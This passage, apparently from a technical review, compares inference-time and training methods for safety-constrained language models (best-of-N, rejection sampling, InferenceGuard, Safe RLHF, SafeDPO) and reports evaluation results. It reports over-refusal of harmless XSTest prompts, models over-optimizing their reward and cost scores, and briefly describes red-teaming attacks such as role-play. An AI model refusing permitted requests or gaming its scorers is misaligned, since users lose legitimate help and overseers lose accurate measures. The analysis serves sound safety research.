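Chittepu and colleagues write that for best-of-N and similar sampling methods the calibrated λ "corresponds to the solution of the expected-cost constrained problem." This is true of λ, but best-of-N may not meet the budget, because the solution is the tilted policy π_λ at the β used in calibration, and best-of-N generally has a different output distribution.

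Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and let F₋(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N

This formula contains no β, and the number of candidates determines how far the output moves from the reference policy. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it selects the top response whether that response wins by 0.1 or by 10.

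At λ = 0.302 in the four-response example, the severely harmful answer has the highest score, so best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the candidates. The table compares four policies, with candidates drawn from the reference policy.

| Policy | Mildly harmful | Severely harmful | Mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact tilted policy | 35% | 8% | 0 |
| Highest r − λc of 20 | 36% | 64% | 2.92 |
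| Random choice from 20, weighted by exp((r − λc)/β) | 35% | 8% | −0.02 |
| Highest reward among the safe candidates of 20 | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |

With two candidates, best-of-N already has a mean cost of 0.27. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as there were responses per prompt in calibration, because the calibrated λ would be too aggressive with fewer. But using more can be dangerous when the highest-scoring responses are also harmful, as in this example.

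The paper's own system met its budgets, and the calibration formula may be the reason. The estimated mean cost in ĝ equals the mean cost of a system that samples K responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). If β is small compared with the differences in score, this system almost always picks the highest-scoring response, so calibrating with 20 responses gives nearly the right λ for best-of-20. The paper gives no numerical value for β, so it is hard to tell how close the match was.

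A developer who wants the tilted policy can use the weighted random choice, whose distribution approaches π_λ as the number of candidates grows. A developer who prefers best-of-N can run it on the calibration prompts at several values of λ and choose the smallest λ that meets the budget. In the example, best-of-20 needs a λ just above 0.5.

### Sampling until a response is safe

The simplest way to enforce the pointwise constraint is rejection sampling. The system draws a response, checks whether its cost is at most zero, and draws again if it isn't. Safe responses keep their relative probabilities, so the output distribution is the starting policy conditioned on safety.

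If each draw is safe with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p. In the four-response example:

| Policy that supplies the draws | Safe probability | Expected draws | Refusals in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 1.4 | 29% |
| Expected-cost optimum, τ = 0 | 0.570 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Reward tilt | 0.353 | 2.8 | 13% |

Filtering produces the truncated tilt, the optimum under the pointwise constraint, only when it is applied to the reward tilt. Filtering the reference policy takes less compute but doesn't account for reward. The middle row covers the case where a developer adds a filter to a model that already meets an average budget.

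A system can also sample from the truncated tilt by drawing responses from the reference policy until it accepts one, rejecting unsafe responses and accepting each safe one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward of safe responses. This takes 1.7 draws on average if r_max is set to the highest safe reward, which is 1. If the developer knows only that no reward exceeds 3, it takes about 13.

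If a response drawn from the reward tilt is safe with probability p, the pointwise constraint lowers the objective by −β log p. Sampling from the reward tilt until a response is safe takes 1/p draws on average, which equals exp(loss/β), where the loss is that drop in the objective. A prompt on which the reward tilt is safe only 0.1% of the time therefore needs 1,000 draws on average. If 1% of prompts are like this and the rest are almost always safe, the average is about 11 draws per prompt, and the difficult prompts account for 10 of them.

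Alternatively, the system can draw a fixed number of candidates, discard the unsafe ones and return the most helpful of the rest. This never returns a flagged response if at least one candidate is safe, but it favors high rewards more strongly than the truncated tilt. With four candidates from the reference policy in the example, it returns the safe answer 94% of the time, versus 87% under the truncated tilt.

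Best-of-N gives the same result if it subtracts a penalty larger than the full range of rewards from each unsafe candidate's reward, because every safe candidate then outranks every unsafe one. A finite penalty is enough because best-of-N uses only rankings, whereas under the tilted policy no finite penalty removes unsafe responses completely.

### When every candidate is unsafe

If each draw is safe with probability p, the chance that none of N independent draws is safe is (1 − p)^N. For the reward tilt in the example, this chance is 1.3% with 10 draws. On a prompt where 0.1% of responses are safe, it is 98% even with 20 draws.

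If every candidate sampled so far violates the pointwise constraint, returning the least harmful one still violates it, and drawing more may take a very long time. Systems usually return a fixed refusal instead, which satisfies the constraint if the refusal is safe for that prompt. The same refusal won't be safe for every prompt, so a developer may need several fallbacks.

Suppose rejection sampling draws from the reward tilt up to N times, accepts each draw with probability p, and returns a fallback if it rejects them all. The output then comes from the truncated tilt with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N and is the fallback otherwise. The fallback is rarely returned on easy prompts but is returned most of the time on the hardest ones. If it is a fixed message that the reference policy rarely writes, the KL term would penalize it heavily. This matters little in practice, because the penalty is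 meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and a message written by a person was not produced by exploiting them.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a two-player zero-sum game. It computes the strategy with a linear program while the system is running, without access to the model's internals. Optimal strategies in such games often randomize between options. A strategy that sometimes returns an unsafe answer could satisfy an expected-cost constraint but would violate the pointwise one.

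### Masking tokens is different from conditioning on a safe ending

Rejection sampling checks only complete responses, so it wastes computation finishing responses that became harmful early. One shortcut is to check each token as the model writes it, remove tokens that would make the text so far harmful, and renormalize the probabilities of the rest. This can keep the final response safe, but it produces a different distribution from conditioning on safety.

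Suppose the reference policy starts a reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. Only 10% of the "Sure" replies are safe, while all of the "Sorry" replies are. Neither word is harmful by itself, so a token filter allows both. Filtering later tokens then forces every "Sure" reply into one of its rare safe endings, so 80% of final replies still start with "Sure".

If we instead condition on a safe ending, "Sure" starts 0.08/0.28, or 29%, of replies, because the overall probability of a safe reply is 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. If all replies have the same reward, conditioning lowers the objective by 1.27β. Token masking lowers it more, by 1.84β, because it makes the rare safe replies that start with "Sure" ten times as common.

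The correct token-by-token rule uses the prefix safety probability s, which is the probability that the reference policy will finish a partial response safely:

π(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × s(prefix + token) / s(prefix)

For "Sure" this gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.28, or 29%, which is the correct probability. When the token probabilities are multiplied over a whole response, the intermediate values of s cancel. A safe response ends up with its reference probability divided by the overall safe probability, and an unsafe response gets zero. Replacing s with the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings, counting unsafe endings as zero, includes reward and gives the truncated tilt.

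Token masking can also reach a dead end, where a partial response looks acceptable but has no safe completion. The filter would then have to remove every continuation.

Enforcing the expected-cost constraint requires the same kind of lookahead, but the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over possible endings replaces s. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact token-level rule would have to average over future tokens, and describe LARA as a heuristic for such methods.

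The three token-level methods tested avoid averaging the exponential of the future score over possible completions. ARGS scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. PARGS trains a model on partial responses, assuming that the beginning of a preferred response is also preferable. CD-Q trains a model to predict the expected future score. Learned judges rated all three less helpful but more harmless than the fine-tuned model the methods started from. CD-Q worked best, probably because it is the only one that predicts how a response will end. Even perfect predictions would not make it exact, because the exponential of an expected score generally differs from the expected exponential.

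### Sequential Monte Carlo

Exact prefix safety probabilities are impractical to compute because they depend on every possible ending. Sequential Monte Carlo can use rough estimates instead. It generates many partial responses in parallel, perhaps 32 tokens at a time. After each block, it weights each partial response by its new estimated safety probability divided by the previous one. It then resamples, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

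When the responses are complete, the system scores them with the real reward and cost models. A safe response gets a weight of exp(r/β) divided by its last estimate, and an unsafe one gets zero. The system then picks one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The estimates cancel over a full response, so their accuracy doesn't affect its total weight. As the number of parallel responses grows, the output distribution approaches the truncated tilt, as long as the estimate is never zero for a partial response that could still end safely.

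With a limited number of parallel responses, poor estimates make the output distribution less accurate. They may also leave no safe response at the end, in which case the system needs a fallback. The system still can't choose a flagged response, because flagged responses get a final weight of zero.

The same algorithm can target the expected-cost optimum by basing its final weights on exp((r − λc)/β). These weights are never zero, so inaccurate sampling can produce high-cost responses too often and push the mean cost over budget.

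### InferenceGuard's running budget

InferenceGuard, the decoding method from Ji and colleagues, tracks the safety of a response while the model writes it. The method keeps a number z that starts at the budget d and changes after each token:

z_(t+1) = (z_t − cost_t)/γ

The discount factor γ is set to 0.999, so z is roughly the remaining budget. If z falls to zero or below, the response gets an infinite penalty. This penalty turns the task into an unconstrained search that needs no multiplier.

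The theorem relies on this infinite penalty to keep a policy within budget almost surely. It applies only if the policy solves the penalized problem exactly and there exists a policy that always stays within budget.

The derivation also assumes that costs are never negative, so a response can't recover once it has gone over budget. Safe RLHF's cost model can give negative scores, and most of the mean costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative. The safety argument still holds with negative scores, because a response that stays within budget throughout also ends within budget. But very safe text early in a response could offset harmful text later, and the infinite penalty would reject some responses that go over budget only temporarily.

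InferenceGuard searches for a good response instead of solving the problem exactly. It extends 128 partial responses by 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. A small network called a critic uses the model's internal state to predict whether a partial response will finish within budget and how well it will do on the task. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five base-model responses to each training prompt.

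InferenceGuard's critic estimates the prefix safety probability, and any unfinished response with an estimate of 50% or less gets the large penalty. The "Sure" replies in the earlier example would all get it, even though a tenth of them end safely. InferenceGuard therefore doesn't sample from the truncated tilt, and Ji and colleagues don't claim that it does.

If every continuation fails the check, the method tries again, blocking at each position the tokens that appeared there in failed attempts. After the last attempt, it proceeds with the continuations it has, even if none is within budget, so the returned response can exceed the budget despite the theorem.

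The next table shows results from the 2025 preprint on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, for one model without safety training (Alpaca-7B) and one with it (Beaver-7B-v3). The method appeared in a journal in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues). "Penalized" methods subtract five times the cost from the reward, while "budgeted" methods apply the large penalty only to responses over budget.

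| Base model | Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Penalized best-of-500 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Budgeted best-of-500 | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
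| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Penalized best-of-200 | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Budgeted best-of-200 | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard, no critic | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

In the best-of-N rows, the penalized version has the lower mean cost on both models, but the budgeted version keeps more responses within budget and is more helpful. The theory predicts this, because the penalty keeps rewarding extra safety in responses that are already safe. But Ji and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 5 without calibrating it to a budget, so a calibrated penalty might have done better.

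Budgeted best-of-500 still exceeds the budget on a third of Alpaca's prompts. If it picks a candidate within budget whenever one exists, all 500 candidates for those prompts must have exceeded the budget. Going from 200 candidates to 500 raised the success rate by less than six percentage points. Plain rejection sampling would therefore be very slow on many dangerous prompts, or would nearly always end in the fallback.

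InferenceGuard probably does better mainly because of its retries. Budgeted beam search, a similar search that doesn't learn from failed attempts, kept 58.9% of Alpaca's responses within budget when it used the same number of partial responses. InferenceGuard without the critic reached 88.1%, and the critic added three more percentage points.

Blocking tokens forces the model toward text it would rarely write. Ji and colleagues argue that sampling from the base model keeps the output close to it, but this doesn't cover the blocked tokens. One of their sample refusals includes the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality", which suggests that fluency can suffer.

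About 300 of Alpaca's 3,400 responses exceeded the budget even with the critic. A final check that replaced each with a suitable refusal would have raised the safety rate to 100%, as measured by the same cost model.

### What a final check can enforce

A final check enforces the pointwise constraint on the learned score even if the earlier steps work badly. Suppose the sampler gives the severely harmful answer in the example twice as often as it should. A filter that flags this answer still blocks it every time, so the mistake only causes more draws or refusals. Under the expected-cost optimum with a budget of zero, the same mistake raises the mean cost to about 0.34. No check on a single response can detect this, because that policy is supposed to give the severely harmful answer 8% of the time.

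Chat systems usually display a response while the model is still writing it, so a user may read harmful text before the final check runs. The system must either hold back the whole response until it passes, or check it in blocks and accept that a safe-looking block can still lead to a harmful ending.

A developer could also enforce an average constraint with a check, by keeping a running total of cost across all users. The system would return a response only if the average, including that response, stayed within budget, and would otherwise refuse. The average would then never exceed the budget, as long as the cost of a refusal never did. But whether a user received a dangerous answer would depend on how harmless other users' conversations had been.

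## Training toward each constraint: Safe RLHF and SafeDPO

Training builds a safety constraint into the model's weights, so the model needs only one sample per prompt after release. Safe RLHF trains toward the expected-cost optimum by adjusting the multiplier λ while it updates the policy. SafeDPO trains toward the truncated tilt by changing which response in a preference pair is labeled as better. In the SafeDPO paper's experiments, SafeDPO gave fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF but refused more harmless requests. A separate 2026 evaluation found that Safe RLHF had the better trade-off.

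### Safe RLHF's alternating updates

At each step of Safe RLHF, the current model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score them. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase r − λc, minus a KL penalty. After that, λ changes according to

ln λ_(k+1) = ln λ_k + α λ_k (mean cost + d)

where the mean cost is a moving average of recent scores and α is a step size. If the mean cost is above the budget −d, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Dai and colleagues used α = 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, with λ starting at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds.

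This is gradient ascent on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive but makes it change more slowly when it is small. Suppose α is 0.04 and the mean cost is 1 above the budget. A λ of 10 grows by about 50% in one update, while a λ of 0.1 grows by only 0.4%. A small λ therefore recovers slowly if the responses turn harmful again. When the constraint is slack, λ should in theory be zero, but under this update it only approaches zero. If the mean cost stays 1 below the budget, λ takes about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.2 and about 1,200 to reach 0.02.

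### What the appendix equations optimize

The appendix to *Safe RLHF* contains a detail that changes the idealized optimum. Its equations 22 to 26 split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. Summed over the tokens of a response, the two adjusted scores are

r̂ = r − (β/2) log(π/π_ref),  ĉ = c + (β/2) log(π/π_ref)

Equation 29 then combines the reward and cost losses and divides by 1 + λ. Ignoring PPO's approximations, training maximizes the average of

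(r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) log(π/π_ref)

The KL shares add up to β(1 + λ)/2, and the division reduces this to β/2. For a fixed λ, the optimal policy is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( 2(r(x,y) − λc(x,y)) / (β(1 + λ)) )

This formula follows from Dai and colleagues' equations, although they don't state it. It is the usual tilt with an effective KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. The two coefficients are equal at λ = 1. Safe RLHF restrains the policy less than β suggests when λ is below 1, and more when λ is above 1.

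The coefficient on the cost is 2λ/(β(1 + λ)), which never exceeds 2/β. As λ grows, the coefficient on the reward shrinks toward zero. The table compares the two tilts in the four-response example with β = 1.

| λ | Unsafe, usual tilt | Unsafe, Safe RLHF's tilt | Refusals, usual tilt | Refusals, Safe RLHF's tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64.7% | 89.7% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
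| 3 | 0.09% | 1.9% | 74.7% | 51.1% |
| Limit for large λ | 0% | 0.23% | 100% | 74.5% |

In the limit, Safe RLHF's tilt has a mean cost of −1.74, so it could not meet a budget of −1.9, although other policies can. This limit probably mattered little in the actual experiments, which used β = 0.1. At that value, one extra unit of cost can reduce a response's odds by a factor of up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

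If λ settles where the mean cost equals the budget, the policy is still a constrained optimum, but for the problem with the effective KL coefficient. In the example with a budget of zero, λ settles at about 0.357, and 43.8% of responses are unsafe, compared with 43.1% under the usual optimum.

The normalization also means that raising λ can increase the mean cost, because a larger λ now weakens the reward's influence. The slope of the mean cost with respect to λ is proportional to −(Var(c) + Cov(r, c)), averaged over prompts. The mean cost therefore rises only if reward and cost have a strong negative covariance, as when helpful responses are usually much safer than unhelpful ones. This is unlikely on prompts where the helpful answer is the dangerous one.

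PPO normally stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved more than a set amount (10% here) in the favorable direction. Equation 28 applies the reward version of this rule to the cost without reversing it, even though the policy should lower the cost. As a result, the rule doesn't limit changes that reduce cost, and it can stop training from lowering the probability of a token that has become too likely. Combining reward and cost into one score before applying the rule would avoid the problem.

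### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the full procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while helpfulness improved. In Elo ratings calculated from human judges' pairwise comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

Besides the constraint, the prompts changed between rounds, and each round used newly labeled responses and new reward and cost models. Before the later rounds, researchers red-teamed the model by writing prompts to attack it. The first-round model, for example, would refuse to name an ideal murder weapon and then discuss suitable weapons anyway. Other successful attacks used role-play, asked for the advantages of something harmful, or dictated the wording of the answer. The evaluation set included some of these red-teaming prompts,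 so the improvement partly reflects progress on attacks similar to those used in training.

The reference policy also changed from Alpaca-7B to the previous round's model, so from the second round on, the KL penalty measured distance from that model. In the idealized version, the tilts from successive rounds multiply, so the final model can be much further from Alpaca-7B than a single round with the same β would allow.

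Training also included a term that kept fitting the model to Alpaca's instruction data. Its weight was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second, and 1 in the third. The tilt formula does not include this term.

### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested whether λ needs to adapt by training models on r − νc with a fixed weight ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved both objectives less than Safe RLHF did.

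In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal λ has the same optimum as the adaptive method, so adaptation can't improve on the best fixed weight if training is exact. Adaptation may help in practice because the right weight is unknown and a grid of seven values is coarse. An adaptive λ can also emphasize safety early in training and helpfulness later, and that order could matter.

The normalization may be another cause, because the formula for the fixed-weight score doesn't divide by 1 + ν. Without that division, a weight of 100 at β = 0.1 gives the cost a coefficient of 1,000 in the exponent, while Safe RLHF's coefficient can't exceed 20. The highest fixed weights would then have penalized cost much more heavily than any λ could.

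### SafeDPO changes the preference pairs

SafeDPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Rearranging the reward-tilt formula gives each response's reward, up to a constant for the prompt, as

u(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can use u in the Bradley–Terry model and minimize −log σ(u(y_w) − u(y_l)), where y_w is now the preferred response and y_l the other one. Training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, with both measured against the reference policy.

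Kim and colleagues take pairs ranked by helpfulness, with a safety label on each response, and apply three rules:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the four-response example, an annotator who judged only helpfulness would prefer the severely harmful answer to the safe one about 88% of the time. SafeDPO swaps the preference labels in those pairs, so the safe answer is always the preferred one. It leaves comparisons between the refusal and the safe answer unchanged and discards comparisons between the two harmful answers.

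SafeDPO then adds a margin Δ for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so the loss becomes −log σ(u(y_w) − u(y_l) − Δ). The training signal stays strong until the gap in u exceeds Δ. The main experiments used Δ = 10 and β = 0.1.

### How far the equivalence proofs reach

Kim and colleagues prove that their relabeled pairs give the same loss as comparisons based on the reward r_c, which is −∞ for every unsafe response. Safe responses keep their ordinary rewards, so comparisons between two safe responses don't change. A safe response always beats an unsafe one under r_c, as it does after the labels are swapped. For two unsafe responses, the Bradley–Terry formula would need the difference between −∞ and −∞, which is undefined. The proof treats such pairs as outside the distribution of comparisons. This is more a choice of definition than a deduction, but it is reasonable because the other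 pairs are enough to determine the truncated tilt.

The data are enough only if they cover every response. Comparisons between safe responses fix their relative odds, and comparisons between safe and unsafe responses push the probability of the unsafe ones toward zero. The dataset in the experiments, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 training entries with two responses each. The loss doesn't directly constrain any other response, so whether the model avoids other unsafe responses depends on how the network generalizes.

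SafeDPO also includes a proposition that the margin doesn't change the optimal policy. This is true when labels are consistent, but not when they conflict. With consistent labels, the optimal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so the gap is already infinite and subtracting a finite margin has no effect. But suppose annotators mark a harmful response unsafe 95% of the time, and otherwise mark it safe and prefer it for its helpfulness. The optimal gap between the safe response and the harmful one is then about 2.9 without a margin and 12.9 with Δ = 10. Conflicting labels are likely in practice, given how often crowdworkers disagreed about safety.

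### Why training doesn't produce exact zeros

A language model's softmax exponentiates finite scores, so no token's probability is exactly zero. The model can therefore approximate the truncated tilt but never match it exactly.

SafeDPO's loss on a mixed pair also keeps falling as the unsafe response becomes rarer, with no minimum at a finite gap. The gradient also shrinks as the gap grows, because it is proportional to σ(Δ − gap). It is below 1% of its maximum when the gap exceeds the margin Δ by 5. In any case, training stops after three passes through the data.

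Training can still strongly suppress an unsafe example. A gap of 10 at β = 0.1 means the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one have fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ relative to the reference policy. But this applies to one exact string, and a paraphrase with the same dangerous content may be affected much less. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both. Other responses then gain probability, and some of those may be unsafe.

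In a breakdown of Kim and colleagues' results on 798 test prompts, the cost model scored only 25 SafeDPO responses above zero.

SafeDPO varies the margin Δ from 0 to 20 and reports a high share of safe responses throughout, even with no margin. At Δ = 50, helpfulness declines. The paper attributes this to the gradient, which at large margins keeps lowering the probability of unsafe responses almost regardless of how unlikely they already are.

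### Preference training for the expected-cost constraint

DPO can also train toward the expected-cost optimum, but this requires responses ranked by r − λc. Annotators rank them by helpfulness and by harm, and the right λ is unknown.

Huang and colleagues first find λ from the dual function, using samples from the reference policy, then train the model once on the combined score. They can reuse the samples for other values of β or other safety margins. Their MoCAN method uses scores from existing reward and safety models, while PeCAN uses preference data. Earlier dual-descent methods instead retrain the policy for each new λ, and alternating updates like Safe RLHF's may oscillate rather than settle. The drawback of fixing λ in advance is that it isn't corrected if the trained model falls short of the tilt, whereas Safe RLHF keeps raising λ while the measured cost is too high.

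A developer can also train in stages, because tilting the reference policy by reward and then by cost gives the constrained optimum. They can run DPO on helpfulness, then run DPO on harmlessness with the resulting policy as the new reference and a KL coefficient of β/λ. SACPO (Wachi et al., 2024) uses this relationship, but the developer must choose λ beforehand.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also starts with a model trained by DPO on helpfulness. It then writes the probability that y₁ is more harmful than y₀ as

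σ( (β/λ) [ log( π_r(y₁|x)/π(y₁|x) ) − log( π_r(y₀|x)/π(y₀|x) ) ] )

where π_r is the helpfulness-trained model. (The paper's longer formula also contains π_ref, which cancels.) For a fixed λ, fitting this to harm rankings is exactly the second stage described above. The method repeats this stage as λ changes, and it trains two models where Safe RLHF trains three. The paper lists SafeDPO among methods for the expected-cost problem, but SafeDPO's derivation starts from the pointwise constraint.

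### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues trained the DPO variants, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model, and used public versions of SACPO and its variant P-SACPO. The table shows scores for one response to each test prompt. The first two columns of scores come from learned reward and cost models, with helpfulness rescaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness gets 10.

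| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

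The third row shows why SafeDPO swaps pairs instead of deleting them. Deleting the pairs in which an unsafe response wins avoids training the model to prefer that response, but it also discards a useful comparison between a safe response and an unsafe one.

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF differed much less in human ratings. Five annotators rated 200 responses per method, two for each of 100 prompts. The safety score was 0.943 for SafeDPO, 0.932 for Safe RLHF and 0.43 for the starting model. The difference of 0.011 between the two methods is well within sampling error for samples of this size. The annotators also rated some SafeDPO responses unsafe, although GPT-4 had classified all of them as safe in the full test set.

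The annotators, who were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, rated the starting model most helpful, at 0.868, compared with 0.499 for SafeDPO and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 seems not to have separated helpfulness from safety. In one example, it gave a detailed list of scams a helpfulness score of 1 out of 10 and gave SafeDPO's suggestion of legal ways to earn money an 8. When both responses were safe, GPT-5.1 still judged SafeDPO's more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 59.7% of comparisons.

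A different pair of scoring models, which closely resembled the ones Safe RLHF had trained against, produced a sharp contrast between averages and individual responses.

| Method | Mean cost | Unsafe responses | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | −11.8 | 8.75% | 10.0 |
| SafeDPO | −7.7 | 4.0% | 1.3 |

Safe RLHF had a much lower mean cost than SafeDPO but more than twice as many unsafe responses. An expected-cost constraint allows this because very low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. Safe RLHF's lead in helpfulness disappeared under the other reward model, and Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF had over-optimized the scores used in training.

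### Over-refusal on XSTest

Models that gave fewer unsafe responses also refused more harmless requests. Kim and colleagues measured both with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 harmful ones. They counted full and partial refusals of the harmless prompts and used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses to the harmful ones.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
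| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF and gave 31 fewer unsafe responses to harmful ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the application. A perfect score on 200 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

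Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, which they say can make the model cautious in borderline cases. But the truncated tilt barely increases refusals on harmless questions, so generalization seems a better explanation. In many mixed pairs, the safe response is probably a refusal, so the network learns to refuse requests that contain alarming words. The margin strengthens those updates. Running XSTest on models trained with different values of Δ would show how much the margin contributes.

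### A 2026 evaluation with the opposite ranking

Safe RLHF outperformed SafeDPO in the LARA experiments, for which Chittepu and colleagues retrained both methods on Llama-3.2-3B. They scored the outputs with the same public reward and cost models used in the first table of SafeDPO's results above, where SafeDPO did better, so the choice of scoring models doesn't explain the reversal.

The two experiments also differed in other ways. Chittepu and colleagues found no public code for SafeDPO, so they wrote their own version of the pair transformation. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails and ran Safe RLHF with a budget of −4. Kim and colleagues reduced Safe RLHF's batch size to 8 to fit in memory, which may have made its training noisier. Over three random seeds, the standard error of the mean cost was 0.63 for Safe RLHF and 0.13 for SafeDPO, so a single Safe RLHF run is weak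 evidence for ranking the methods.

Rankings of P-SACPO and SafeDPO also conflict. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reports that its own method is much better than SafeDPO and about as good as P-SACPO, which would put P-SACPO well ahead of SafeDPO. But Kim and colleagues found SafeDPO both safer and more helpful than P-SACPO. Each paper compared its own method with versions of its competitors, and small differences in tuning could account for much of the disagreement.

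### More than the constraint changes

Even a reliable ranking of Safe RLHF and SafeDPO would not show which constraint works better, because the methods differ in many other ways.

| | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical target | Expected-cost optimum | Truncated tilt |
| Responses used to train the policy | New ones from the current model | A fixed dataset |
| Human labels | Helpfulness rankings, harmlessness rankings, safety labels | Helpfulness rankings, safety labels |
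| Networks needed while training the policy | Six | Two |
| Total training time measured by Kim and colleagues | About 9.8 hours | About 23 minutes |
| Main safety setting | Budget | Margin |

Any of these could affect the results. Safe RLHF trains on responses sampled from the current model, so it can correct that model's mistakes, but it can also exploit errors in the reward and cost models. SafeDPO avoids this problem because it trains without learned reward or cost models, but it gets no feedback on responses outside its dataset.

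Comparing the DPO variants better isolates the effect of how the data is used, because they share one algorithm. DPO trained on harmlessness with a margin of 10 gave safe responses 93.9% of the time and scored 3.4 on helpfulness, while SafeDPO gave safe responses 97.2% of the time and scored 4.9. This supports ranking safe responses by helpfulness instead of harmlessness, but none of the variants compared had an expected-cost constraint.

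A direct test of the two constraints would use the same algorithm, prompts, scoring models and starting model for both. One DPO run could label sampled pairs using r − λc, with λ calibrated to an expected-cost budget, and another could label them using r_c and discard pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If both runs used the same β and no extra margin, and each was repeated with several random seeds, a difference in unsafe responses or over-refusal would be much easier to attribute to the constraint.
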